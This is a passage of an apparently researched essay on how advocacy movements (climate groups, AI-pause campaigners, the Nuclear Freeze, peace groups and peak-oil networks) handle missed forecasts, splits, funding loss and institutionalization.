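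The *Bulletin* gets worldwide news coverage whenever it announces a Doomsday Clock setting, and it has never had to explain a missed doomsday. But an official can't use the setting to decide anything. The clock also has little room left to move closer to midnight. Its last two moves in that direction were of one second and four seconds, and it is hard to say what a second represents.

### An honest update or moved goalposts?

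A group that says "the danger is real, but later than we thought" may be correcting an error or trying to avoid being proved wrong. The correction is more credible if the group states its old claim and withdraws it, and if events could prove the new claim wrong too. It also matters whether the group's demands changed with the claim. A demand that never depended on the date, such as satellite inspections, can stay the same. But a group that still wants an immediate stop to all launches after moving its date back by many years should explain why. Otherwise, people may suspect that the forecast was never the reason for the demand.

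| Reframing | Old claim withdrawn? | What would count against the new claim? | Did the demands change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich's 200 million deaths since 1968 | No | Nothing, since a running total of deaths never falls | No |
| ZPG becomes Population Connection | In part: it admits the error about farming but calls it unforeseeable | Very little, since it warns of a "potential" for famine and other crises | Yes, it softened the two-child limit |
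| "12 years" follows "100 months" | Not in the slogans, though the IPCC explained its new estimate | Warming stays below 1.5°C although emissions barely fall by 2030 | Not much |
| "Every tenth of a degree" after 1.5°C | Largely, once UN leaders admitted that the world would exceed the limit | Further warming does little further damage | Slightly, with more weight on removing carbon dioxide |
| The Doomsday Clock's settings | It had no dated claim to withdraw | No future event | Not in any fixed way |

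Ehrlich's count of deaths is the clearest case of changing the criteria after a forecast failed. But he also paid his bet in full and, as both Hoff and Nater report, acknowledged errors in the book, so it makes more sense to apply the test to claims than to people. Population Connection is harder to judge. It did change its demands, but under pressure from women's health advocates, and the failed forecast seems to have had little to do with it. The change of policy was real, but it is weak evidence that the group learned anything about forecasting. The climate movement does best on the second question, because the limits it campaigns on come from published estimates that other scientists can check and revise.

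A group could pass this test every time and still forecast poorly. If it openly withdrew a 40% forecast every five years and replaced it with another specific one, nobody could accuse it of moving the goalposts, but each period without the predicted event would still count against its forecasting.

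## Why coalitions split after a disappointment

Reframing a missed prediction can hold a coalition together only if its members accept the new framing. After a missed date, some members may want to announce a later one while others conclude that the coalition has been too polite, and the two groups may stop working together.

Suppose fifty people stop coming to the satellite group's meetings after 2035 passes quietly. If they stay home, the group has lost them to attrition. If they leave together and found a rival group, it has split. Kretschmer, in *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements*, calls such a split a schism and uses "factionalism" for organized rivalry among people who still share a group or movement. The satellite group might also expel the fifty, perhaps for damaging a launch site. Or they might form a second group with everyone's agreement, so that one can block launch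 sites while the other lobbies. This division of labor can look just like a split from outside. The best clue is whether the two groups still share people, money or plans.

Splits are easier to notice when a movement is shrinking than when it is booming. According to Kretschmer, they are common during booms, when there is enough money and interest to support a second group, but few outsiders pay attention because the original group survives. When a movement is shrinking, people look for the cause and find the quarrels. A study of the British anti-nuclear movement that Kretschmer cites found that its members had disagreed about policy and strategy from the start, but the disagreements became much more visible once the movement declined. A list of famous splits would therefore exaggerate how often disappointment causes a split.

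### What the members disagree about

Benford, who had found that disarmament activists demoralized themselves by stressing urgency, also studied their quarrels in a 1993 paper on what he called frame disputes. Members can disagree about what is real, what to do, or how to present the cause to the public. After a missed date, the satellite group's members might disagree about whether the danger is late or was never there, whether to keep lobbying, and whether to admit the mistake in public. According to Kretschmer's summary of the study, the groups with the most radical and the most moderate frames had the worst conflicts, both internally and with other groups, and eventually fell apart. The study covers one movement, and the quarrels weren't about a failed forecast.

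The belief that time has run out can turn a disagreement about dates into one about tactics. Suppose lobbying for satellite inspections takes ten years and works half the time. Suppose also that blocking launch sites has a 10% chance of forcing a ban within three years, but that failure makes enemies, so ten years of lobbying afterward works only 30% of the time.

| Plan | Chance of success if the orbit has 3 years left | Chance of success if it has 15 years left |
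|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 0% | 50% |
| Block launch sites first, then lobby | 10% | 37% |

A member should choose the blockade if they put the chance of the short deadline above about 57%, and lobby if they put it lower. Two people who share every value and agree on how bad the loss would be could therefore still end up in different organizations because one puts that chance at 70% and the other at 40%.

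A coalition might say that governments must act by 2030. If it then moves its forecast of the danger to a later date, that should calm its members. If governments do nothing by 2030, the effect is the opposite, because the danger is as close as ever and lobbying has just failed. Both are disappointments, but only the missed deadline gives members a new reason for drastic tactics.

Most of the research is about the second situation. Thomas, Ye and colleagues (2024) summarize nine experiments in *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation*. The 1,663 participants read that a movement of theirs had succeeded or failed. The movements included campaigns over the environment, immigration and abortion. Failure made people more likely to distance themselves from the movement, but also to endorse radical tactics. People who had imagined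 using conventional tactics became more willing to try something else.

Thomas and colleagues then built a computer simulation in which protesters reacted as the people in the experiments had. Protesters could reinterpret a failure as a success ("we did not change the law, but we built a movement"), either alone or after hearing from others in their network. When the authorities were responsive and protesters could reinterpret failures, a moderate movement lasted. When the authorities kept refusing and protesters could not reinterpret the refusals, all the protesters stopped, though they would have used radical methods if they had started again. The simulation depends on experiments in which people only imagined protesting, so it is better evidence that failure can push people in different directions than of how many will go each way.

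When governments ignore a campaign deadline, members can blame the governments, and having a shared enemy helps keep them together. The obvious people to blame for a failed forecast are the forecasters, who may be the group's own leaders. Members who had doubted the date might naturally demand new leaders, but neither the climate groups nor the AI groups discussed below provide a clear example of a split over blame for a forecast.

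The way a group makes decisions affects whether its quarrels end in a split. According to Kretschmer, the sociologist William Gamson compared 53 American protest groups and found that centralized ones were best at avoiding splits, while those with flat structures were far more vulnerable. She adds that small groups whose members trust one another can often manage with consensus. Consensus becomes harder as they grow, because newcomers have weaker ties to the founders and often want different things. A group that recruits quickly by announcing a frightening date may have many such newcomers when the date passes.

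### Does a radical wing help the moderates?

If a movement splits into a radical group and a moderate one, the radicals might discredit the moderates or make them look reasonable. Researchers call either result a radical flank effect. The sociologist Herbert Haines looked for it in the finances of seven American civil rights organizations from 1952 to 1970. According to the description of his book in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), outside income generally rose for the moderate organizations from 1957 and fell after 1965 for the two most radical, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee and the Congress of Racial Equality. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped increase the moderates' income.

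But 46% of the income figures were estimated or missing. Haines also left out the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims, even though he argued that fear of such groups made the moderates more acceptable. The same events could also have produced both trends. Police attacks on peaceful marchers, for example, might have brought in donations for the moderates while persuading some activists that moderation was hopeless.

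*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments that avoided this problem. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group. The researchers varied the first group's tactics and aims separately and kept the description of the moderate group the same. In the first experiment, 1,116 people read about animal rights groups. The radical tactics included blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks with blood, and the radical aim was to end all human use of animal products. In the second experiment, 1,656 people read about climate groups, and the radical tactics included throwing stones at the cars of oil company employees.

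Radical tactics by one group raised average support for a moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100 in the climate experiment. Both effects are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. If you picked at random one person who had read about a radical group and one who had read about a peaceful group, the first would support the moderates more strongly about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics also lowered support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, about four times the moderates' gain.

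Radical aims did not raise support for the moderates in either experiment. This result matters for timelines because the radical aim in the climate experiment was mostly a shorter deadline. The moderate version of the first group wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, while the radical version wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. The shorter deadline made the group that demanded it less popular and had no detectable effect on support for the other group. So a faction that breaks away to demand the same policy much sooner probably can't count on making its former colleagues look reasonable.

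Simpson and colleagues point out that their design favored a positive effect. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which encouraged them to compare the groups. Nobody tried to persuade them that the groups were really one, which opponents do outside an experiment.

Studies of real protests have found weaker or less consistent effects. In 2022, Just Stop Oil, a group that wanted to end new oil and gas projects, disrupted a major British motorway for a week. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the protest. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of the moderate group Friends of the Earth. Sam Nadel, who directs the research organization behind the study, wrote in Big Issue that awareness of the protest "made people more likely" to support the moderates. The survey can't quite show this,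 because people who started following climate news that week for any reason might have both noticed the protest and warmed to Friends of the Earth. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) write in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* that surveys around real events have supported the flank effect only "to a very small extent".

*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) examined how news coverage in Germany of Last Generation, a group that blocked roads, related to views of Fridays for Future, the school strike movement. A language model rated how favorable 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments were to Fridays for Future. Over periods of 30 days, more coverage of Last Generation went with friendlier articles about the school strikers and friendlier comments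 in left-leaning outlets, but more hostile comments in right-leaning ones. The positive effects did not appear over longer periods. People who comment on news sites are hardly typical of the public, but the result suggests that a radical wing may help moderates with people who already lean their way and hurt them with others.

Support for a cause can survive disruptive protest. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme tactics could turn people against the activists but did not reduce support for the climate movement as a whole. Simpson and colleagues also found no damage to the wider causes.

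### Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil

Extinction Rebellion (XR) began in Britain in 2018. It demanded that the government tell the truth about the climate emergency, cut greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by 2025, and be led by a citizens' assembly. In April 2019 its members occupied parts of central London for 11 days. British newspapers mentioned the group more than 4,000 times that month, but it lost momentum when the pandemic began.

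XR moved away from its best-known tactic two years before its deadline. On January 1, 2023, in a statement headlined "We Quit", Extinction Rebellion UK (2023) announced that it would "temporarily shift away from public disruption as a primary tactic" and put "relationships over roadblocks". It complained that emissions were still rising but kept the 2025 demand.

Disruptive climate protest continued in Britain after the change because other groups had already taken it up. The British news site The Canary describes two of them, Insulate Britain and Just Stop Oil, as offshoots of XR. Novara Media's *Goodbye to Just Stop Oil. Or Is It?* argues that XR could step back because Just Stop Oil, which shared many of its people, was there to carry on the protests that risked arrest. This looks more like a division of labor than a split, although it is unclear how much of it anyone planned. *Just Stop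 Oil*, an encyclopedia article, reports a more formal arrangement in January 2024, when Just Stop Oil became one of four groups under a coordinating body called Umbrella. Gamson's finding would have suggested trouble for XR, which described itself as decentralized and non-hierarchical, but XR seems to have organized its separation from the other groups without a public break.

XR's first big event under the new approach, in April 2023, drew about 30,000 people to Parliament Square, short of the 100,000 it had hoped for. Berglund and colleagues found that much smaller disruptive protests by Just Stop Oil still got more press coverage that month. A group that gives up disruption may gain goodwill but could lose the attention that brought in its members.

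When its 2025 deadline for net zero arrived, Extinction Rebellion UK said in *It's 2025… now what?* (2025) that "no we are not backing down". The group said it had been right to demand that deadline, and it adopted the argument that every tenth of a degree matters. It placed the blame outside the movement: "To say our leaders have 'failed' implies they tried."

Extinction Rebellion UK's *XRUK 2025-26 Strategy* says that the 2025 demand "will not be met" and proposes that members "revisit and redefine" it together. It mentions constant financial instability and burnout, and says the movement has often been "fragmented and in conflict with itself". It also reports that the public tends to lump together all groups that use nonviolent direct action. This makes the flank effect less likely, since people can't prefer moderates to radicals if they see them as the same group.

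Just Stop Oil said in March 2025 that it had won and would therefore stop its disruptive protests. It had demanded that the government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects, and the Labour government elected in 2024 had adopted a ban on new North Sea oil and gas licenses. Berglund and colleagues think the group helped to push licensing up the political agenda, but they found no sign that it changed public opinion on the issue, and they consider it impossible to say whether any party would have taken a different position without it. In their small 2023 survey, 83% of 250 people had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably well.

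The courts may also have influenced the decision. In July 2024 judges sentenced five of the group's activists to between four and five years in prison. A group that depends on volunteers willing to be arrested will have trouble finding them when they risk sentences that long, whether or not it has won. *Extinction Rebellion says 'we quit'*, a 2023 article in The Conversation by a writer with 20 years' experience in such movements, argued that these movements rarely last more than a few years. If that is right, both groups might have faded at about the same time even if their demands had included no date.

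### PauseAI and Stop AI

AI safety campaigners have had a similar argument about tactics. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international pause in training the most powerful AI systems and protests only within the law. Stop AI, based in the San Francisco Bay Area, split from PauseAI in 2024 over whether to use civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and it wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work.

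PauseAI's and Stop AI's demands would both still make sense if the forecast moved fifteen years later. Someone who thinks AGI can never be made safe has a reason to ban it whenever it might arrive. The date matters more to a group's choice of tactics, which can depend on it. As in the satellite example, blocking a doorway makes much more sense to someone who thinks slower methods will come too late.

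In November 2025, Stop AI said that one of its co-founders had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's money, and that the co-founder had renounced nonviolence. The group said it had expelled him and told the police it was worried about the safety of people at AI companies. OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco offices to stay inside for a time. The account of the assault comes from Stop AI, which had a strong interest in distancing itself from him.

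This was the expulsion of one person, so it is weak evidence about how coalitions divide. It does illustrate a weakness in the common argument that peaceful protest works better than violence. A member who has come to believe that peaceful protest is failing and that everyone will soon die may not be persuaded by it. If a group expects disaster within a few years, its commitment to nonviolence is more secure when its members also believe that attacking people is wrong whatever the odds.

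In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The man had posted in PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had no role in the group. Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates may benefit more from the contrast with radicals if they openly separate themselves, but that opponents could reverse the effect by successfully linking the two. The two groups' similar names probably make them easier to link. The researchers' experiments used invented groups and tested nothing as serious as a firebomb at someone's home, so they give moderate AI groups no reason to expect a benefit from such an attack.

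### Did the deadlines cause the splits?

The order of events suggests that disappointment over a missed date did not cause these separations. Just Stop Oil was active from 2022 and XR gave up disruption at the start of 2023, both well before the end of 2025. Stop AI split off in 2024, before the best-known AI forecasts moved later. If a date contributed to these separations, it did so while people still believed in it.

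Short deadlines probably made the choice of tactics more urgent. XR's original case for mass arrests depended heavily on how little time was left, and Stop AI's case for civil disobedience does too. But movements without deadlines have also quarrelled over tactics. Kretschmer describes how Students for a Democratic Society, a leading group in the American movement against the Vietnam War, divided over violent tactics when its political opportunities narrowed. Strict pacifists, whose objection to war doesn't depend on a forecast, have repeatedly clashed with more pragmatic peace campaigners.

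PauseAI and Stop AI remained separate after forecasts moved later in 2025, although they should have grown closer if a short timeline was the only reason they split. This is weak evidence, since the forecasts moved by only a few years and organizations rarely merge once they have their own leaders and habits. It fits better with the view that the deadline intensified an older disagreement about breaking the law.

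The advocacy coalition framework led us to expect splits where a date was part of the policy core. XR is the closest case here to a fair test of that prediction. British law already required net zero by 2050, so moving XR's second demand to 2040 would have made it much less distinctive. The date was therefore close to the core, and XR missed it completely. Yet there was no obvious schism in 2025. The group's own strategy describes money trouble, exhaustion and confusion about what to demand next, which is closer to attrition.

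XR may have escaped a split because 2025 was a campaign deadline, so its members could blame the government and agree that the danger was as real as before. A coalition whose forecast of disaster had failed would not have that excuse. A split might also have happened earlier and less visibly, if the people who cared most about the deadline left for Just Stop Oil before it passed.

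## Money and members when attention falls

Extinction Rebellion was short of money and its members were exhausted when its 2025 deadline passed, but it did not visibly split. Many advocacy groups end without a public quarrel, when donations stop covering the rent or the last few volunteers get tired. To tell whether a slipped timeline caused such a decline, we need to know where the group's money and labor came from and whether they would have run out anyway.

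### Why fear alone doesn't pay for a movement

Older theories explained social movements by grievances, holding that people organize once they are angry or afraid enough. McCarthy and Zald's resource mobilization theory starts instead from money and labor. It assumes that almost any society has enough discontent to support a movement if somebody can organize and pay for it. They give the example of Medicare, the public health insurance program. A group created by the AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, organized older Americans to lobby for the program only after the bill was before Congress. If the theory is right, the satellite group could shrink even while the public remains as worried about debris as ever.

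McCarthy and Zald also distinguish supporters who meet one another in local chapters from "isolated constituents", who know the organization only through its mailings and the news. An isolated donor has no friends in the group to let down, and several other causes compete for the same $50. McCarthy and Zald therefore expected income from isolated donors to be unstable, like spending on nonessentials. They also expected older organizations to outlast newer ones, because the older ones already have a known name and fundraising experience. They illustrated these hypotheses with cases but did not test them.

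They also predicted that an organization with many isolated donors would spend more of its money on advertising. This could be a problem for a group with a timeline, because a letter saying that the orbit has three years left will probably raise more than one saying it has fifteen. The group's income may then depend on a near date even if its policy demands don't.

### Attention falls even when nobody has missed a date

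In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to American domestic problems usually rises and falls in a regular pattern, which he called the issue-attention cycle. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, describes five stages:

1. The problem exists, and some experts are alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which is also confident that somebody can fix the problem quickly.
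3. People realize that fixing it would be expensive and would take benefits away from many of them.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, bored or unwilling to think about it, and another issue takes its place.
5. The problem gets less attention, with occasional revivals, but the agencies and programs created at the peak mostly live on.

Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if most people didn't suffer from it, powerful groups or a majority benefited from the arrangements that caused it, and it was no longer exciting. A predicted technological disaster, such as a satellite collision, fits this description well. Nobody has suffered from it yet, an industry profits from the technology, and television has nothing exciting to show in a year without collisions.

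The cycle makes it hard to measure the damage from a missed date. If the satellite group warns in 2030, at the height of public alarm, that disaster will come by 2035, Downs would expect interest to have faded by 2035 whether or not the forecast was right. A drop in donations that year could be due to the failed forecast, ordinary boredom, or both.

People can stop paying attention to a cause and still support it. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* reviewed a decade of polls and found that people had largely stopped naming pollution among the country's biggest problems, but that support for environmental protection had held up. A group that depends on mail donors could lose much of its income in such a period even though the public still agrees with it. It might also notice the change late. Peters and Hogwood (1985) found in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*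 that organizational activity peaks with public concern or just after it, so a group may still be expanding when concern has begun to fall.

### How grants and dues fail

Suppose the satellite group spends $600,000 a year. It could raise that from three foundations giving $200,000 each, or from 12,000 members paying $50 each.

Suppose a group gets a third of its budget from each of three foundations. If each foundation has a 15% chance of leaving in any given year, and they decide independently, there is a 39% chance that the group loses at least one within a year and a 77% chance that it does within three years. All three could also leave together, since they may have the same advisers and read the same evaluations. But foundations can keep funding the group even when its issue isn't in the news every week.

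No single person can do much harm to a group funded by dues. If 15% of members leave in a normal year and the same number join, income hardly changes. But when news coverage stops, it stops for all 12,000 members. If 30% then leave each year and nobody joins, after three years the group has about 4,100 members and an income of $206,000, two-thirds less than it started with.

A missed date might persuade a program officer that the group has poor judgment, or end the news coverage that was bringing in members. Having both grants and income from members helps most when the two are lost for separate reasons, but a widely publicized failed forecast could affect both.

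### The Nuclear Freeze

In 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg circulated a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She argued that nuclear war was becoming more likely because both countries were planning missiles accurate enough to destroy the other's on the ground, so each would feel pressure to fire first in a crisis. The Nuclear Freeze campaign grew from her proposal. Its urgency came from the schedule for the new weapons and from members of the Reagan administration who talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war, but it didn't predict a date for the war.

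The nuclear freeze campaign peaked in 1982. On June 12, up to a million people demonstrated in New York. In August the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution, 204 to 202. That fall several states held referendums on a freeze, and only Arizona's voters rejected it. The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, 278 to 149, but it was not binding, and later that month the House voted to fund the MX, a new missile the campaign opposed. The Senate set the freeze aside in October.

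President Reagan opposed the nuclear freeze, but his administration opened talks with the Soviet Union on reducing long-range missiles in 1982. In March 1983 he proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system to shoot down incoming missiles, which gave voters who feared nuclear war an alternative to the freeze. He won 49 states in 1984 against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze.

News coverage declined after 1983, and grants for local organizing became harder to get. Colwell and Bond (1994) report in *American Peace Movement Organizations* that the most complete national directory of peace groups listed 8,800 in 1986 and 7,700 a year later. They also cite a book by Pam Solo, a key campaign staff member, who blamed internal problems as well: power struggles, poor coordination, elitism, and too many activities with too little direction.

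The campaign had not predicted a date for war, but the feeling that war was close faded. The new American missiles began arriving in Europe in late 1983 and no war followed. This was weak evidence against the claim that the risk was rising, and experts were not reassured. In January 1984 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set its Doomsday Clock at three minutes to midnight, the closest since the 1950s. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system had falsely reported an American missile attack, but the public didn't learn of it until the 1990s. The campaign was therefore losing support while the danger may have been near its height, which is consistent with Downs's theory. The danger eased later, after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate their medium-range missiles.

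In 1987 the Freeze campaign merged with SANE, a group founded in 1957 to oppose nuclear testing. SANE had shrunk after the partial test ban of 1963, then grown from about 4,000 members in the late 1970s to about 150,000. It had a national office and canvassers who raised money door to door, while the Freeze had many local groups with loose ties to its headquarters. The merged organization took the name SANE/Freeze and became Peace Action in 1993. It still exists more than thirty years after the Cold War ended, though it has never drawn crowds like those of 1982.

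The sociologist David Meyer (2024) credits antinuclear campaigns with helping to limit nuclear testing, some weapons systems and military spending, so the campaign was not a failure just because it faded. Its short life was not unusual either. Kleidman (1994) compares the umbrella groups behind three large American peace campaigns, which he dates to 1936–1937, 1957–1963 and 1979–1986. None of these campaigns lasted much more than seven years, so a peace group that budgets for a longer boom is taking a considerable risk.

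### Which peace groups closed as the Cold War ended

The best evidence on which groups closed comes from a survey that Colwell designed in 1988. She sampled every group in the national directory with an annual budget of at least $30,000 and 5% of the rest, most of which were smaller. Of those, 411 answered. When she and her colleagues tried to reach them again in 1992, 57 had definitely closed or stopped working on peace and another 33 had apparently disappeared, a loss of 22% in four years. Comparing the number of groups in each sample that answered in 1988 with the number that remained in 1992 shows that losses differed greatly by size.

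| | Larger groups | Mostly smaller groups |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in 1988 | 272 | 139 |
| Closed or presumed closed by 1992 | 39 (14%) | 51 (37%) |
| Share founded between 1980 and 1987 | 47% | 67% |
| Median members, 1988 and 1992 | 1,500 and 1,000 | 63 and 45 |
| Median yearly spending, 1988 and 1992 | $85,000 and $110,700 | $6,250 and $2,800 |

The smaller groups made up more than nine-tenths of the movement, so the overall closure rate of 22% is misleadingly low. If each sample represents the part of the directory it came from, about 35% of American peace groups closed in those four years. Even this may be too low, since groups that were failing in 1988 were less likely to fill in a long questionnaire. Spending by the larger survivors roughly kept up with inflation, while typical spending among the smaller ones fell by more than half.

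A 35% loss is high compared with losses among environmental groups in North Carolina. Kim (2012), in *Resource Mobilization and Organizational Mortality in the North Carolina Environmental Movement, 2003-2009*, found that 35 of 177 groups, or 20%, had become inactive after seven years. That is about 3% a year, against about 10% a year for the peace groups. The studies cover different decades and causes, so the difference is only a rough estimate of how much the end of the Cold War raised the closure rate among peace groups. But it suggests that the closures went well beyond the normal turnover of small groups.

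In 1995, the sociologists Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo used the peace survey to look for traits that predicted survival, expecting professional groups to do better. According to Kim, they found that small local groups with a moderate degree of professionalization were more likely to close than those run entirely by volunteers. One plausible reason is that a group with a part-time employee has to raise a salary every month, while a few volunteers can keep a group going with a phone list and somewhere to meet. A volunteer group's closure is also harder to confirm. The finding may not apply to other movements, since Kim cites studies of poor people's organizations and of women's and racial-ethnic organizations in which paid staff made no significant difference.

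Many of the surviving groups had purposes beyond the Soviet-American arms race. In 1988, eliminating nuclear weapons was among the three goals that groups most often ranked as most important. By 1992 it had dropped out of the top three, while social justice remained, and groups put more emphasis on the environment. Groups also reported that the 1991 Gulf War had affected them more than the changes in the Soviet bloc. Some of this shift in goals may have occurred because groups that worked only on nuclear weapons had closed.

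### Surviving as a small core

A movement can also survive without keeping most of its groups. *Abeyance* (Taylor and Crossley, 2022) defines the term as a holding pattern in which a movement sustains itself in a hostile political climate and so links one period of mass activity to the next. Verta Taylor developed the idea in a 1989 study of the National Woman's Party, a group of former campaigners for women's suffrage. From 1945 to the 1960s, when feminism had little public support, its members kept lobbying for an Equal Rights Amendment to the US Constitution.

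Taylor described five features that held such a core together. Members had stayed for a long time, in many cases since the suffrage campaign. They were committed enough to the goal to make sacrifices for it. The party was exclusive and preferred a few devoted members to a large, casual following. Its leadership was centralized, which kept it stable. And it had a culture of its own, with close friendships and shared memories of the suffrage fight. The party also had a house near the Capitol, a gift from a wealthy supporter, where some members lived. The house needed upkeep, but unlike an annual grant, it didn't have to be renewed.

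The party lasted long enough to lobby for the ban on sex discrimination in employment that Congress added to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and for the new feminist organizations of the late 1960s to take up its amendment. But its exclusiveness meant that it attracted few young women, and most of its members were white, well-off and aging. The traits that help a small core survive can also put off newcomers when the public becomes interested again.

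SANE kept a core of the antinuclear movement together between the test ban and the Freeze, and such cores still exist. Meyer describes the Oak Ridge Environmental Peace Alliance marching to the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee on the eve of the anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing. The anniversary gives activists a reason to meet each year that doesn't depend on any forecast.

### When the largest funder leaves

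For decades after the Freeze, research institutes and policy groups that depended on foundations did much of the work on nuclear danger in the United States. The MacArthur Foundation was the largest of these funders, providing an estimated share of about a third to about half of the foundation money for nuclear work. In 2021 it announced that it would make its last nuclear grants and leave the field.

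MacArthur had invested heavily in reducing the world's stocks of the materials used to make nuclear weapons, and an outside evaluation found little prospect of reaching that goal. No forecast of nuclear war had failed. Seven months after MacArthur announced that it would stop funding nuclear work, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and began making nuclear threats. Public concern about nuclear war rose while organizations working on it were looking for replacement money or planning cuts. Other philanthropists started new nuclear funds, but these replaced only part of the lost money.

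Mail donors would probably have given more after the invasion, so this case shows how differently the two kinds of income can change. It also shows that good forecasting doesn't protect a group from losing a funder, since a foundation can believe a warning and still conclude that the work isn't producing results and that its money would do more good elsewhere.

### Peak oil, where the forecast was the purpose

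Peak oil is the point at which world oil production reaches its maximum and begins to decline. The idea gained much of its authority from the geologist M. King Hubbert, who predicted in 1956 that production in the continental United States would peak between about 1965 and 1970, and it peaked in 1970. Hubbert assumed that production follows a bell-shaped curve and that the area under the curve is the total amount of oil that companies will ever extract, so production peaks when they have extracted about half of that total.

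Forecasters applied this method to world oil production, but they had to revise the dates they predicted for its peak. In 1974 Hubbert suggested a peak in about 1995. In 1998 the geologist Colin Campbell and the petroleum engineer Jean Laherrère predicted that conventional oil production would begin to decline before 2010. Kenneth Deffeyes, a Princeton geologist, partly in jest, named Thanksgiving Day 2005 as the peak. Activists expected shortages, economic collapse or both, and when oil reached $147 a barrel in July 2008, many thought the decline had begun.

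The forecasts depended on knowing the total amount of oil that companies would eventually extract, and that amount grew. High prices encouraged companies to combine horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which forces fluid into shale at high pressure to release the oil. American crude production rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 12 million in 2019, well above the record set in 1970. World production also rose.

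In 2010 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, said that production of conventional crude had probably peaked in 2006, close to what Campbell and Laherrère had predicted. But this was little help to the groups that had told people to prepare for empty gas stations, because drivers do not care whether their fuel comes from conventional wells.

The Oil Drum, a website started in 2005, was a center of technical discussion about peak oil. In July 2013 its editors announced that they would stop publishing and archive the site. They blamed a shrinking number of contributors and the cost of running it. Oil still cost about $100 a barrel, and the price collapse of late 2014 came too late to be the cause. Growing shale production may have made the subject less interesting to the experts who volunteered, but volunteer websites also close for many ordinary reasons. The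 site's main loss was skilled labor, which a foundation grant might not have replaced.

Some of the groups that lasted already had a second purpose. The Transition Towns movement began in England in 2006 to prepare communities for both peak oil and climate change, and later worked on local food, energy and repair projects. The Post Carbon Institute, an American nonprofit, turned its Energy Bulletin site into Resilience.org and wrote more about climate, ecological limits and community life, while arguing that the shale boom would not last. This fits the finding from the sects that a purpose broader than the prediction helps a group survive, though a few well-known survivors are weak evidence.

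### Which supporters stayed

Supporters seem to have stayed longest when they knew one another and had a reason to take part that didn't depend on the forecast. Colwell and Bond name four organizations that had formed the core of the American peace movement since the First World War: the American Friends Service Committee, the Fellowship of Reconciliation, the War Resisters League and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The first three are pacifist, so their members have no reason to leave when a particular war looks less likely.

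It is harder to tell which kind of funding lasted best, because the 1988 survey did not cover all sources of income, an omission that Colwell and Bond regret. We therefore can't tell whether the groups that closed had been funded differently from those that survived. In 1992, 85% of the larger surviving peace groups received gifts from individuals, 64% received foundation grants and 51% collected dues, so most had more than one source of income. Among the smaller survivors, the figures were 57%, 16% and 45%. Individual cases suggest that mail donations are the most sensitive to news coverage, and that depending on a single large funder is dangerous, however loyal it has been.

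The survey gives only limited support to the common view that the movement's church-based groups are the most likely to survive because churches provide meeting rooms, volunteers and some money even when the public has lost interest. In 1988, 100 of the 411 groups (24%) said they served a religious constituency. In 1992, about 26% of the surviving groups that answered a similar question called themselves primarily religious. If religious groups had been much better at surviving, their share should have risen more, although the two questions differed enough to hide a modest advantage.

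## Institutionalization: from campaign to permanent body

A campaign that has lost its crowds can continue if someone is paid or legally required to carry on its work. Institutionalization is the shift from a campaign to lasting staff, routines, official bodies or law. The satellite group could become a professional organization by replacing its volunteers with a director, an accountant and several analysts. It could persuade the government to open an orbital safety office, which would answer to ministers and not to the group. Or it could win a law requiring operators to bring down dead satellites within five years, a rule that engineers might also write into a technical standard.

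These three forms would fare differently if 2035 passed uneventfully. The professional organization would still have a monthly payroll to meet, so disappointed donors could hurt it about as much as before. The safety office would have a line in the budget, which officials usually renew unless someone objects. The five-year rule would stay in force until somebody gathered the votes to repeal it. Unlike a campaign, a law doesn't need its supporters to keep acting, so it probably protects a cause from a missed date better than any excuse for the forecast would.

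### What happens to a movement that hires staff

The sociologist Robert Michels gave the pessimistic account in 1911, in a book based largely on Germany's Social Democratic Party. He argued that a large party needs full-time officials, who learn skills and control information that ordinary members lack, so the members cannot easily replace them. The officials also come to depend on their posts and start avoiding risks to the party, even when its aims require them. Michels called this drift toward rule by a few the "iron law of oligarchy". If he was right, the satellite group's staff would want to keep the office open whether or not they still believed in the danger.

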